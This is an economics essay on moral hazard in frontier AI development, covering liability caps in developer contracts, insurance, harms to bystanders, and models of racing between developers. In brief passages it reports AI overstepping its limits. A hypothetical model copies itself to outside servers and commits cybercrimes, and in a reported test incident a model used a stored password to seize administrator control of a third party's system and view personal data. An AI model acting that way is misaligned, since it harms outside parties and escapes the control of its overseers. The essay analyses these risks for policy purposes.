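# Moral hazard in AI development, and how liability and insurance could correct it

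## Moral hazard and the economics of taking care

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the cost. Insurers coined the term for policyholders who grow careless about fire once they are insured, and economists have since applied it to banks, employers, doctors and governments. It now applies to artificial intelligence because a few companies, known as frontier developers, decide how fast to train and release the most capable general-purpose models but do not automatically pay for the damage those models do. A customer might lose a week's business, a stranger might lose their savings to a fraud, and taxpayers might have to fund the clean-up.

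Lawyers and economists have proposed making the companies bear some of that cost, mainly through damages, safety rules and insurance. Which of these could work depends on what is wrong with the incentives, and people use "moral hazard" for more than one such problem.

### The strict sense and the loose one

In the strict sense, moral hazard needs a contract. A homeowner buys fire insurance and then decides how careful to be. Before the purchase, the homeowner paid for every precaution and got the whole benefit. Now the homeowner still pays for precautions, but most of the benefit goes to the insurer, which has fewer claims to pay. The insurer can write some precautions into the policy, such as the number of fire extinguishers, but not how closely people watch the stove. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, define the problem in similar terms, as one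 party to an incomplete contract making choices after signing that impose costs on the other.

The economist Kenneth Arrow brought moral hazard into economics in 1963, in an article asking why markets offered so little full insurance for medical care. The best-known reply came from Mark Pauly in 1968. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, quotes his central point that insured patients' greater use of care is a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". The cost of each patient's extra care is spread across everyone's premiums, so the patient pays almost none of it. Pauly concluded that full insurance may not be worth having, and Arrow agreed. Applied to AI, the argument assumes only that people at frontier developers respond to costs as other people do, not that they are reckless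 or dishonest.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, explained that the parties can't simply agree on the right amount of care because one side can't see what the other does. If an insurer could watch everything a policyholder did, it could cover the whole loss and penalise carelessness directly. Since it usually can't, the two compromise and the policyholder keeps part of the risk, for instance through a deductible, the first part of any loss that the policyholder pays. Holmstrom also proved that extra information about the hidden action, even if very imperfect, can make both sides better off. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, also analysed insurers who observe care separately from those who do not.

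In the loose sense, moral hazard doesn't require a contract, so any company that leaves part of its costs to others is in a position of moral hazard. Economists call most of these cases externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Parra and Winter give the example of a factory that pollutes a river upstream of a city. The factory and the city's water users have no contract, so the harm is strictly an externality and not moral hazard. They admit that the line is "tenuous", though. Anyone who regards law and custom as one large social contract, as Hobbes did, can call every externality a moral hazard. Arnott and Stiglitz take an intermediate position in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, where insurance may be "explicit or implicit" as long as it changes the chance of the loss. A government that everyone expects to step in after a disaster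 would count as an implicit insurer.

Adverse selection is easier to distinguish from moral hazard because it arises when one side knows something relevant before the contract begins that the other does not. An example is a developer that knows its newest model failed an internal safety test and applies for insurance without disclosing it. It would be moral hazard if the developer passed the test honestly, bought the policy and then halved its testing team.

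The strict sense of moral hazard exactly fits an AI company's relationship with its insurer. The company has no contract with bystanders, such as someone whose hospital goes offline after an AI-assisted attack, so harm to them is more accurately called an externality. Customers do have a contract, and the company keeps making decisions they can't see about monitoring, security and updates, so part of the problem there is moral hazard in the strict sense. But the company trained the model before most customers signed up, and any flaws it already knew about by then look more like adverse selection.

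An insurer can refuse cover, send inspectors or raise the price, and it has reason to because it bears the loss. A large business customer can sometimes bargain in the same way. A bystander has no chance to bargain, so only the law can shift the cost of the bystander's harm back to the company.

### How much care is enough

A company pays the full cost of a precaution but saves only part of the harm prevented, regardless of who would have borne the rest. The standard model of accidents expresses this problem mathematically. According to the history in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner developed the underlying ideas informally in the 1960s and 1970s, and John Brown gave the first formal proofs in 1973.

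Let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *H* the harm if it happens. More care lowers the probability, but each further dollar lowers it by less. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it does best at the level of *x* that minimises

*x + p(x)H*.

At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, −*p′(x)H* = 1.

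This standard minimizes the cost of care plus expected accident losses, so it can stop short of the safest possible level. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if no care is taken. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The total is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would mean fewer accidents. A company that chose high care would be wasting money from society's point of view, because it would spend 3 more to reduce expected losses by 2.

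Now suppose the company would itself lose only *E*, some part of *H*. That part includes any damages it would have to pay, its own wrecked equipment and the sales it would lose afterwards. The company minimises

*x + p(x)E*,

and it stops spending when −*p′(x)E* = 1. As long as *E* is smaller than *H*, it stops too early. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, uses this formula for someone whose assets are too small to cover the harm. Insolvency is only one of the things that can hold *E* down, however. Insurance does it too, and so do gaps in the law and victims who never sue.

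An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer runs a system that could cause $100 billion of harm, and the yearly probability of that harm is 0.02·e^(−2x), where *x* is the developer's spending on care in billions of dollars. With no spending, the risk is 2% a year, and each additional $1 billion divides it by about 7.4.

| Harm the company would bear | Care it chooses per year | Yearly risk | Expected harm per year | Care plus expected harm |
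|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $693m | 0.5% | $500m | $1,193m |
| $50bn | $347m | 1% | $1,000m | $1,347m |
| $20bn | none | 2% | $2,000m | $2,000m |

The first row shows the social optimum. Expected harm is 2e^(−2x) in billions, so an extra dollar of care reduces it by 4e^(−2x) dollars. Care is optimal when that reduction equals one dollar, which gives *x* = ½ ln 4, or $693 million. Halving the company's exposure halves its benefit from each precaution, so it spends only ½ ln 2, or $347 million, and the risk doubles. With exposure of $20 billion, even the first dollar of care saves the company only 80 cents, so it spends nothing, although that dollar would reduce society's expected harm by four dollars.

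Small gaps in liability do far less damage than large ones. A company that bore $80 billion of the $100 billion would choose a risk of 0.625%, and the total cost to society would be only about $13 million a year above the minimum. The excess is roughly $150 million at $50 billion and roughly $800 million at $20 billion. On these numbers, making a company pay for all of the harm isn't vital, but getting its exposure well past $25 billion matters a great deal. No precaution pays for itself below that level, so raising the company's exposure from $5 billion to $20 billion would achieve nothing.

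That sharp threshold is specific to the curve in the example. If the first precautions were very cheap and very effective, as they often are, a company with little at stake would still take some. In general, lower exposure never leads to more care in this model, and usually leads to less.

The model also assumes that the company knows the curve and weighs a small chance of an enormous loss as calmly as a routine expense. With a new technology, the company may misjudge the odds in either direction. Another simplification is that only the company can prevent the accident. This is reasonable when the victim is a bystander, but less so when the victim is a customer, who can check an AI system's work before relying on it.

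### Doing it carefully, and doing it less

Risk depends both on how much someone spends on precaution for a given amount of activity and on how much of the activity they carry out. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, called the first the care level and the second the activity level. A driver's care level is how attentively they take each bend, and their activity level is how many miles they drive. For a frontier developer, testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is a matter of care, while the number of models it trains and releases is a matter of activity.

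People can take proper care each time they do something and still do it too often. In an example from Shavell's later textbook treatment, each time a person engages in an activity, proper care costs 3 and the expected losses to others are still 10. The person's total benefit is 40 from doing it once, 60 from twice, 69 from three times and 71 from four. Twice is best for society, because the third time adds 9 in benefit and 13 in costs. But someone who takes proper care every time and never pays for the remaining accidents will do it three times, because the third time adds 9 in benefit and costs them only 3. Someone who pays for neither care nor accidents will do it four times.

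The invented AI example works the same way if each released system carries its own separate risk. With the right amount of care, one system costs society $1,193 million a year: $693 million in precautions and $500 million in remaining expected harm. A developer that paid for the precautions but none of the harm would release any system worth more than $693 million a year to it. If it released a system worth $900 million a year, society would be about $300 million a year worse off, even though the developer had taken the right amount of care.

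That last figure assumes that the developer captures all the benefit, which is often false. If users gain far more from a system than they pay for it, or if other people copy its useful ideas, some of the benefit also goes to others, and this pushes the developer towards too little activity. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, and the answer will differ between systems.

### Customers and strangers

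How much of the harm a company bears also depends on who gets hurt. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies an old distinction to frontier AI. In a product accident the victims are the company's own customers, and in a non-product accident they are third parties with no contract with the company. Trout gives a large-scale example of each. In the product accident, a business uses another company's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug that shuts down a core technology platform. In the non-product accident, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

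Customers, unlike strangers, can put pressure on a careless firm by buying from someone else. Suppose, using Shavell's figures, that a product costs 10 to make and that spending 2 more on safety would cut the expected losses per unit from 9 to 3. A careless firm can sell at 10, while a careful one has to charge 12. But a customer who knows the risks and would have to bear any loss adds the expected loss to the price, and so compares 19 with 15. That customer buys from the careful firm, and no court has to be involved.

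Whether market pressure makes a business take care depends on what its customers know. Shavell's 1980 article gives the example of restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, the dirty ones lose customers. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so no restaurant has a reason to spend more. If diners underestimate even the average risk, they will also eat out too often.

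AI customers probably fall somewhere between these cases. A business can try out a coding agent on its own software and will soon notice ordinary mistakes, but it is much less likely to spot a flaw that shows up once in a million uses. According to Trout's review of the theoretical literature, the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level, although a company's reputation can make up for some of what they can't see. Lost sales therefore put part of a product accident into *E* even without legal liability, more reliably for frequent small failures than for rare large ones.

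People who aren't a developer's customers can't pressure it to take care by refusing to buy its product. A developer that injures them might still lose customers who are appalled or worried about their own safety, but nothing ties the size of that loss to the harm done. Trout therefore expects liability to matter more for non-product accidents.

One accident can harm both customers and strangers. When the coding agent's bug takes down the platform, the business that bought the agent is a customer, and the thousands of people who relied on the platform are strangers to the developer. Their losses will affect what the business is willing to pay for the agent only if the business expects to pay compensation or lose trade because of them.

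## How losses from AI pass to users, customers and the public

When an AI system causes a loss, whoever it harms bears the loss unless a contract, a court, an insurer or a government shifts some of it to someone else. AI companies write the standard contracts, which leave most losses with the customer. People who never signed one can in principle claim everything they lost, but they need legal grounds and a defendant able to pay. The amounts in the three cases below are invented, but the contract terms are real.

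### A consumer who follows a chatbot's advice

Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, gets a wrong answer and ends up in hospital with a $30,000 bill. The subscriber and their health insurer pay it.

If the chatbot was Claude, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply. Anthropic offers the service "as is", without promising accurate answers, and users agree not to rely on an answer without checking it independently. Anthropic also caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the user's last six months of payments. This subscriber has paid $120 in six months, so winning in court would recover at most 0.4% of the hospital bill, and few lawyers would take the case.

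OpenAI's liability limit for users of its free services is also $100 for most claims, according to an automated summary in *OpenAI Service Terms* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' contracts.

These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and Anthropic's terms acknowledge that some places don't allow all of them. In the United Kingdom, for example, a business can't use a consumer contract to limit its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. Courts would probably be more willing to enforce the cap for purely financial losses, such as a penalty for following bad tax advice. People who say chatbots injured them or their relatives are already suing in American courts, so judges will have to decide how far some of these limits apply.

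The consumer terms also include an indemnity, which is a promise by the user to cover Anthropic's legal costs and damages from any claim arising from their use of the service. If the subscriber had passed the advice on to a neighbour, who fell ill and sued Anthropic, the company could ask the subscriber to pay. It probably wouldn't get much, since few individuals could cover a large award.

So the developer pays almost nothing. The subscriber loses wages and pays whatever part of the bill their insurance doesn't cover. The insurer spreads the rest across everyone's premiums, or taxpayers cover it if the insurance is public, so some of the people who pay may never have used a chatbot.

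### A business whose agent deletes its data

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, often with direct access to a company's software. Suppose a retailer pays $200,000 a year for a model and lets an agent built on it maintain the order database. The agent deletes the database, and the backups are months old. The retailer spends $300,000 on rebuilding it, loses $1.5 million in sales and owes its own customers $700,000 for late deliveries, for a total of $2.5 million.

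Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the retailer can't recover lost revenue, lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses. For any other losses, Anthropic will pay no more than the customer's last 12 months of fees. The retailer could therefore recover at most $200,000, or 8% of its loss. It would also have to show that Anthropic broke the contract or was negligent, and Anthropic promises very little in the contract about how well the model works. A single arbitrator would decide the case, in Dublin for European and British customers and in San Francisco for everyone else. Customers also give up the right to join a class action, so if the same flaw harmed 500 businesses, each would have to bring its own case.

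OpenAI's business customers seem to be in a similar position. An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes binding arbitration and a liability limit of 12 months' payments.

Some very small businesses have even less protection, because Anthropic applies its consumer terms to its coding agent, Claude Code, when people use it through a personal subscription. If a freelance programmer pays $100 a month and the agent wrecks a client's website, the programmer is responsible for everything the agent did, can recover at most $600 from Anthropic, and has promised to cover Anthropic if the client sues the company.

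Anthropic has told investors, in a prospectus prepared in 2026 for selling shares to the public, that its liability caps may not fully protect it. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), which drew on a September version of the prospectus, reported that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported that the caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, and gave deleted data and unwanted financial transactions as examples of what an agent could do. The law hasn't settled when an agent's action binds the person or organisation that deployed it.

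The public version of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed on October 26, lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure to warn as possible grounds for claims (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Anthropic also noted that courts have not yet decided whether an AI system is a product or a service, which could affect how much the company has to pay.

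These warnings are weak evidence of what courts will do, since companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Still, the warnings mean that a developer can't safely assume $200,000 is the most it could lose on the retailer's account.

### The losses that developers agree to cover

The caps have one large exception, for intellectual property claims. If someone sues a business customer, claiming that its paid use of Claude infringed a copyright or other intellectual property, Anthropic promises to defend the case and pay the damages. This promise is uncapped, because the 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also indemnify enterprise customers for what its models produce. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Google, Microsoft, Adobe, IBM and others had made similar promises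 by the end of 2023, though generally not to people using free versions.

Anthropic's promise explicitly covers the data it used to train its models, which customers can't inspect. It excludes infringements from the customer's own data, from changes the customer made, or from uses the customer should have known were unlawful. So each side roughly covers the risk it controls. The retailer in the database case has no comparable protection. If its customers sue over their late deliveries, it can't pass the $700,000 on, because their claims don't involve intellectual property.

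The prospectus draws investors' attention to the cost of such promises. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, as well as a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance "didn't fully pay for". The settlement went to a group of authors who had sued Anthropic directly over books it had copied from pirate libraries, so it didn't come from an indemnity. The company, and therefore its shareholders, bore the uninsured part.

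The authors had no contract with Anthropic over those books, so they were bystanders to its business, but they made it pay. They had advantages that most bystanders lack. They could sue together as a class, and American copyright law sets damages for each work copied, without requiring the owner to prove a financial loss. Music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That is about $150,000 a song, the most the law allows for deliberate infringement.

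The copyright cases show that a developer can end up bearing a large loss suffered by outsiders. A developer might not bear the same share of a loss from a cyberattack, where the victim has to prove both the damage and the developer's part in it.

### A bystander and a cyberattack

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a clinic's network and shuts down the clinic's systems for two weeks. The clinic loses $4 million in repairs and cancelled appointments, and some patients wait longer for treatment. The criminal owes the clinic compensation, but the police never identify the criminal. The clinic's cyber insurance pays its limit of $2 million, and the clinic bears the other $2 million. Nobody compensates the patients for the delay. If the clinic is public or gets emergency help, taxpayers also bear some of the loss.

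The developer's terms don't bind the clinic, because the clinic never agreed to them. A developer and its customer can decide which of them will pay an injured stranger, but they can't reduce what the stranger can claim. If the clinic sued the developer, the $100 limit, the arbitration requirement and the ban on class actions wouldn't apply.

In that respect the clinic is better off than the subscriber or the retailer, but it may have trouble proving its claim. It would have to find out that the attacker used a model, and which one, then persuade a court that the developer should have prevented this use and that the attack would have failed without the model. If it can't do all of this, the developer pays nothing, even without a contract limiting its liability.

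Contracts affect who pays if such a claim succeeds. Anthropic requires each business customer to indemnify it, without a cap, against claims arising from use that breaks its usage policy, including use by the customer's own users. This indemnity is worth very little against an anonymous criminal. But if the criminal had used a coding app that a small company had built on Claude, that company would have promised to pay the damages Anthropic owed. The indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract, but ordinary negligence is not among the listed exclusions.

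AI can harm outsiders even when no criminal or customer misuses it. Almazora describes how an error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Four Anthropic models reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One used a stored password to take administrator control of a third party's system, changed its settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight. The developer and its testing partner made the safety decisions, but the damage was to other people's systems.

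The prospectus discusses such risks at length, but mainly as possible losses to the company. In an opinion piece, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that the company should also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors, so the omission isn't surprising. But as a result, even a serious harm barely counts as a risk in the document if nobody can make Anthropic pay for it.

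Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This duty may well influence its managers' decisions. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce it, so the duty gives the clinic no way to recover its money.

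### What customers will pay for

A developer whose damages are capped can still have reason to protect its customers, because customers who know the risks will pay more for a safer agent. If the law instead made the developer pay for databases its agent deleted, the developer would have reason to prevent the deletions and would add their expected cost to its price. Both arrangements lead to the same level of care if customers are well informed.

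In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that for widely sold products, market pressure and regulation already give manufacturers strong reasons to be careful, so the threat of lawsuits may add little. They looked at small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found little sign that the growth of product liability had made any of them safer. They also estimated that for every dollar that reaches a victim, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative costs.

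John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year that this evidence fell far short of showing that liability adds nothing, and that Polinsky and Shavell had overlooked or dismissed other benefits of the law. One difficulty is that markets, regulators and courts affect each other. Customers may learn from a lawsuit that a product is dangerous, but they may never hear about a dispute that goes to private arbitration.

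For AI, the argument works best where customers often see failures. Suppose a developer could make any of three improvements, each of which would cost $10 million a year and prevent $16 million of expected harm. Society would gain $6 million from each.

- The first prevents small, frequent errors in customers' software. Customers notice the difference and will pay $16 million more, so the developer makes the improvement even if it owes no damages.
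- The second prevents a rare failure that would wipe out customers' data. Customers have never seen it happen and take it half as seriously as they should. They will pay only $8 million more, so the developer doesn't make the improvement.
- The third prevents criminals from using the model against strangers. Customers gain nothing from it and may pay nothing for it.

Better information alone would fix the second case. If an independent tester published reliable failure rates, customers might pay the full $16 million. This is partly why the legal scholars Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, supported both transparency and broad freedom for developers, users and intermediaries to divide liability by contract. They made an exception for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

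Information alone doesn't help in the third case, because a customer might know exactly how useful a model is to criminals and still have no financial reason to avoid it. Weil and Arnold compare this to climate change, where decades of fairly clear science did not by themselves make fossil fuel companies bear the cost of their emissions.

The copyright indemnities are some evidence that business customers can get better terms when they worry about a risk. Several large suppliers offered the same protection within a short period, as one would expect if customers were asking for it. But copyright lawsuits are a familiar risk with an obvious financial cost, and customers might not press as hard for protection against a failure that none of them had experienced.

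Customers who want the newest model quickly can push a developer to take less care. Anthropic's prospectus warns that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt the company's competitive position and its relationships with customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

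Developers can reasonably object that the retailer should have kept better backups. Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and often that is the user. The retailer knows which of its databases matter, decides what the agent may access and can ask an employee to approve every deletion. Anthropic makes business customers responsible for deciding whether a person should review the model's work before they use it.

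Making the developer pay for every loss would also create moral hazard among customers. A retailer that expected full compensation would have less reason to pay for backups.

The cheapest precaution for one customer may not be the cheapest overall. Suppose good backups cost each business $5,000 a year, and the developer could prevent most of the same losses by spending $2 million on a system that stops the agent before any irreversible deletion. Backups would be cheaper for 100 customers, at $500,000 in total, but more expensive for 1,000, at $5 million. Popular models have far more than 1,000 customers, which favours prevention by the developer wherever one technical change works for everybody. Customers should still handle precautions that depend on knowing their particular business.

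Checking is also harder than it looks. A person who asks a chatbot about their medicines because they can't easily see a doctor would need a doctor to check the answer. In businesses, people who supervise AI systems can come to rely on them too much or lose the authority to overrule them. Chakravorti notes that the prospectus itself acknowledges that human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity. If the agent saves money only because nobody has time to check its work, the customer isn't in a good position to prevent its mistakes.

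Even where customers should bear part of the loss, a cap based on fees divides it strangely. In the database case, the developer pays at most the first $200,000, and the retailer bears the remaining $2.3 million. The developer is like a policyholder with a small deductible, and the retailer is in effect its insurer. Once a loss passes the cap, the developer owes nothing more under the contract, however large the loss becomes. Like an insurer, the retailer cannot see how carefully the developer works, but it usually lacks an insurer's power to inspect the developer or price the risk.

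Regulators have only begun to say who should pay when neither the developer nor the user expected the harm. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, Free Press Journal reported. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

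Some bystanders can protect themselves too. The clinic could have updated its software sooner or kept its most important systems off the internet, though its patients had no way to protect themselves. A rule that always compensated the clinic in full would give it less reason to take these precautions.

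## How competition for speed affects investment in safety

A company in a race could neglect safety even if it had to pay for all the harm it caused, because time spent on safety could let a rival take the market. Frontier developers face both this pressure and moral hazard, but damages and insurance mainly address moral hazard.

### Racing and moral hazard

The hypothetical developer from the care model shows how the two problems differ. Its system could cause $100 billion of harm. When it bears all of that harm, it spends $693 million a year on care and runs a 0.5% risk. In a second case, the developer also has an equally good rival. Being first with the year's best model is worth $20 billion more than being second, and every $100 million of care delays the release enough to lower the developer's chance of being first by one percentage point. That percentage point is worth $200 million,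 so each dollar of care now costs the developer three dollars, one in spending and two in lost expected winnings.

The developer stops spending on care when another dollar would prevent less than three dollars of expected harm. It spends $144 million and accepts a risk of 1.5%, three times the best level, even though it expects to pay for every accident.

| | Company bears $100bn | Company bears $50bn |
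|---|---|---|
| No race | $693m on care, 0.5% risk | $347m on care, 1% risk |
| Race for a $20bn prize | $144m on care, 1.5% risk | nothing on care, 2% risk |

The rival faces the same choice and cuts its care too. Each company still has an even chance of being first, so neither has gained anything, but care plus expected harm now costs each of them $1,644 million a year instead of $1,193 million. Each would be $451 million a year better off if it could rely on the other to take full care and did the same itself.

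The race also makes moral hazard harder to correct. It raises the exposure at which this developer starts to take care from $25 billion to $75 billion. A law that raised the developer's exposure from $25 billion to $70 billion would cut the risk from 2% to about 0.7% without a race, but would have no effect during one. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) makes a similar point about companies that couldn't pay for a catastrophe, arguing that the race further weakens their already weak incentives. However, the race can't reduce care at a company with so little at stake that it already takes none.

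Some hurry is also justified. If nobody else could supply the model, users would have to wait for it, and that would be a real drawback of taking more care. In the example, society loses little from the delay because a rival supplies much the same model.

Economists who model AI races have begun to separate these motives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into the effect of discounting the future, the hazard that each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the second is moral hazard, even in the loose sense. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with no outside victim. Developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster, but risk a setback that harms only themselves. Suppose two equal developers would split the prize if both worked safely, and one that cut corners would lose everything if it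 had a setback. Even without the money saved, one of them gains by cutting corners whenever the chance of a setback is below 50%, because it trades half the prize for a better-than-even chance of all of it.

### A model of the race

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that a journal published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be so powerful that only first place matters.

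Each team starts with a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. *c* is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so full safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

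A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a safe win by another team as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, each knows the other's capability, and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its speed would fall to 1.0, and the rival could win by choosing a level just under 0.2. The rival's AI would then cause a disaster about 80% of the time, but the rival would take that chance because it has nothing to lose. The leader can't go above 0.3 without risking defeat, since at that level the rival could catch up only by taking no precautions at all. The more capable team therefore wins with a safety level of 0.3, which still leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

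In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the rival valued the leader's safe success half as much as its own, *e* would be 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%. One way to lower *e* is a windfall clause, in which developers promise to share extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses this race model to study the idea.

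More teams make the race more dangerous. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams, again up to a maximum of 1. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens half the time with two equal teams and a fifth of the time with five. But a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning by the same amount in either case, so a team with more rivals has less to lose from cutting.

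The model also includes an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Racing to the precipice* reports, as a surprising result, that teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. A team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to gamble, but one that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety. A stronger team that expects this cuts its own safety to stay ahead. For some values of *μ* and *e*, knowing only one's own capability can be more dangerous than knowing everyone's.

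This result does not show that developers should hide their progress, because the teams in this model choose only once and so can't agree to slow down and then check on each other. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms decide how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy may therefore make a race less intense when developers can't cooperate, but undermine an agreement when they can. Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. If so, developers' beliefs about the danger matter a great deal to whether they keep racing.

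There is some evidence that people act as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. But the participants had no engineers, regulators or customers to answer to, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

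The 2013 model is only a rough guide to the AI industry. Several frontier developers now sell competing AI systems at the same time, and one that comes second can still earn billions. The smaller the gap between winning and losing, the less reason developers have to cut safety. The model also treats every precaution as slowing development, but some don't, such as a test that runs while engineers finish other work.

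### How fast to adopt, and when rivals can cooperate

Racing also leaves less time to find out how dangerous a technology is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be disastrous. In the model, users learn about the danger over time, and some can't go back to the old technology once they have switched.

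This gives society a reason to wait. Suppose adopting a new system in hospitals this year instead of next is worth $1 billion, but there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that will be discovered within the year and cause $20 billion of damage if hospitals are already using it. Adopting early gains $1 billion but costs $2 billion in expected damage, so it is better to wait. A supplier that would bear only a quarter of the damage weighs the $1 billion gain against an expected loss of $500 million and goes ahead.

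Acemoglu and Lensman concluded that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. They also found that adoption should sometimes be slower when a technology improves more quickly, if the damage it might do grows with its productivity. In their model, companies adopt too fast even without a race because they don't bear all the damage, which is moral hazard in the loose sense. A race would make them adopt even faster, because a supplier that waited a year would also lose customers to one that didn't.

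In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competing developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from mutual caution and suffer badly if nobody is careful. It also helps if a developer loses little by being cautious alone and gains little by exploiting the caution of others.

The two racing developers from the earlier example do badly on the last two conditions. If only one of them returned to full care, its combined cost of care and expected harm would fall by $451 million, but its chance of being first would fall by about 5.5 percentage points, which would cost it $1.1 billion. It would end up about $650 million worse off, and its rival would gain the $1.1 billion. Each company would like both to be careful, but would lose money by going first. *The AI Risk Spectrum*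 (2025) describes the result as companies investing less in safety than they would prefer while keeping roughly the same places in the race.

Anthropic gave almost exactly this reason for changing its own safety policy. It dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that just wanted to go faster could say the same thing, so the explanation doesn't prove that rivals forced the change. But Anthropic also wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported.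 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

Trout's review of the economics literature adds several reasons why competition could reduce safety spending even if nobody were racing for a single prize.

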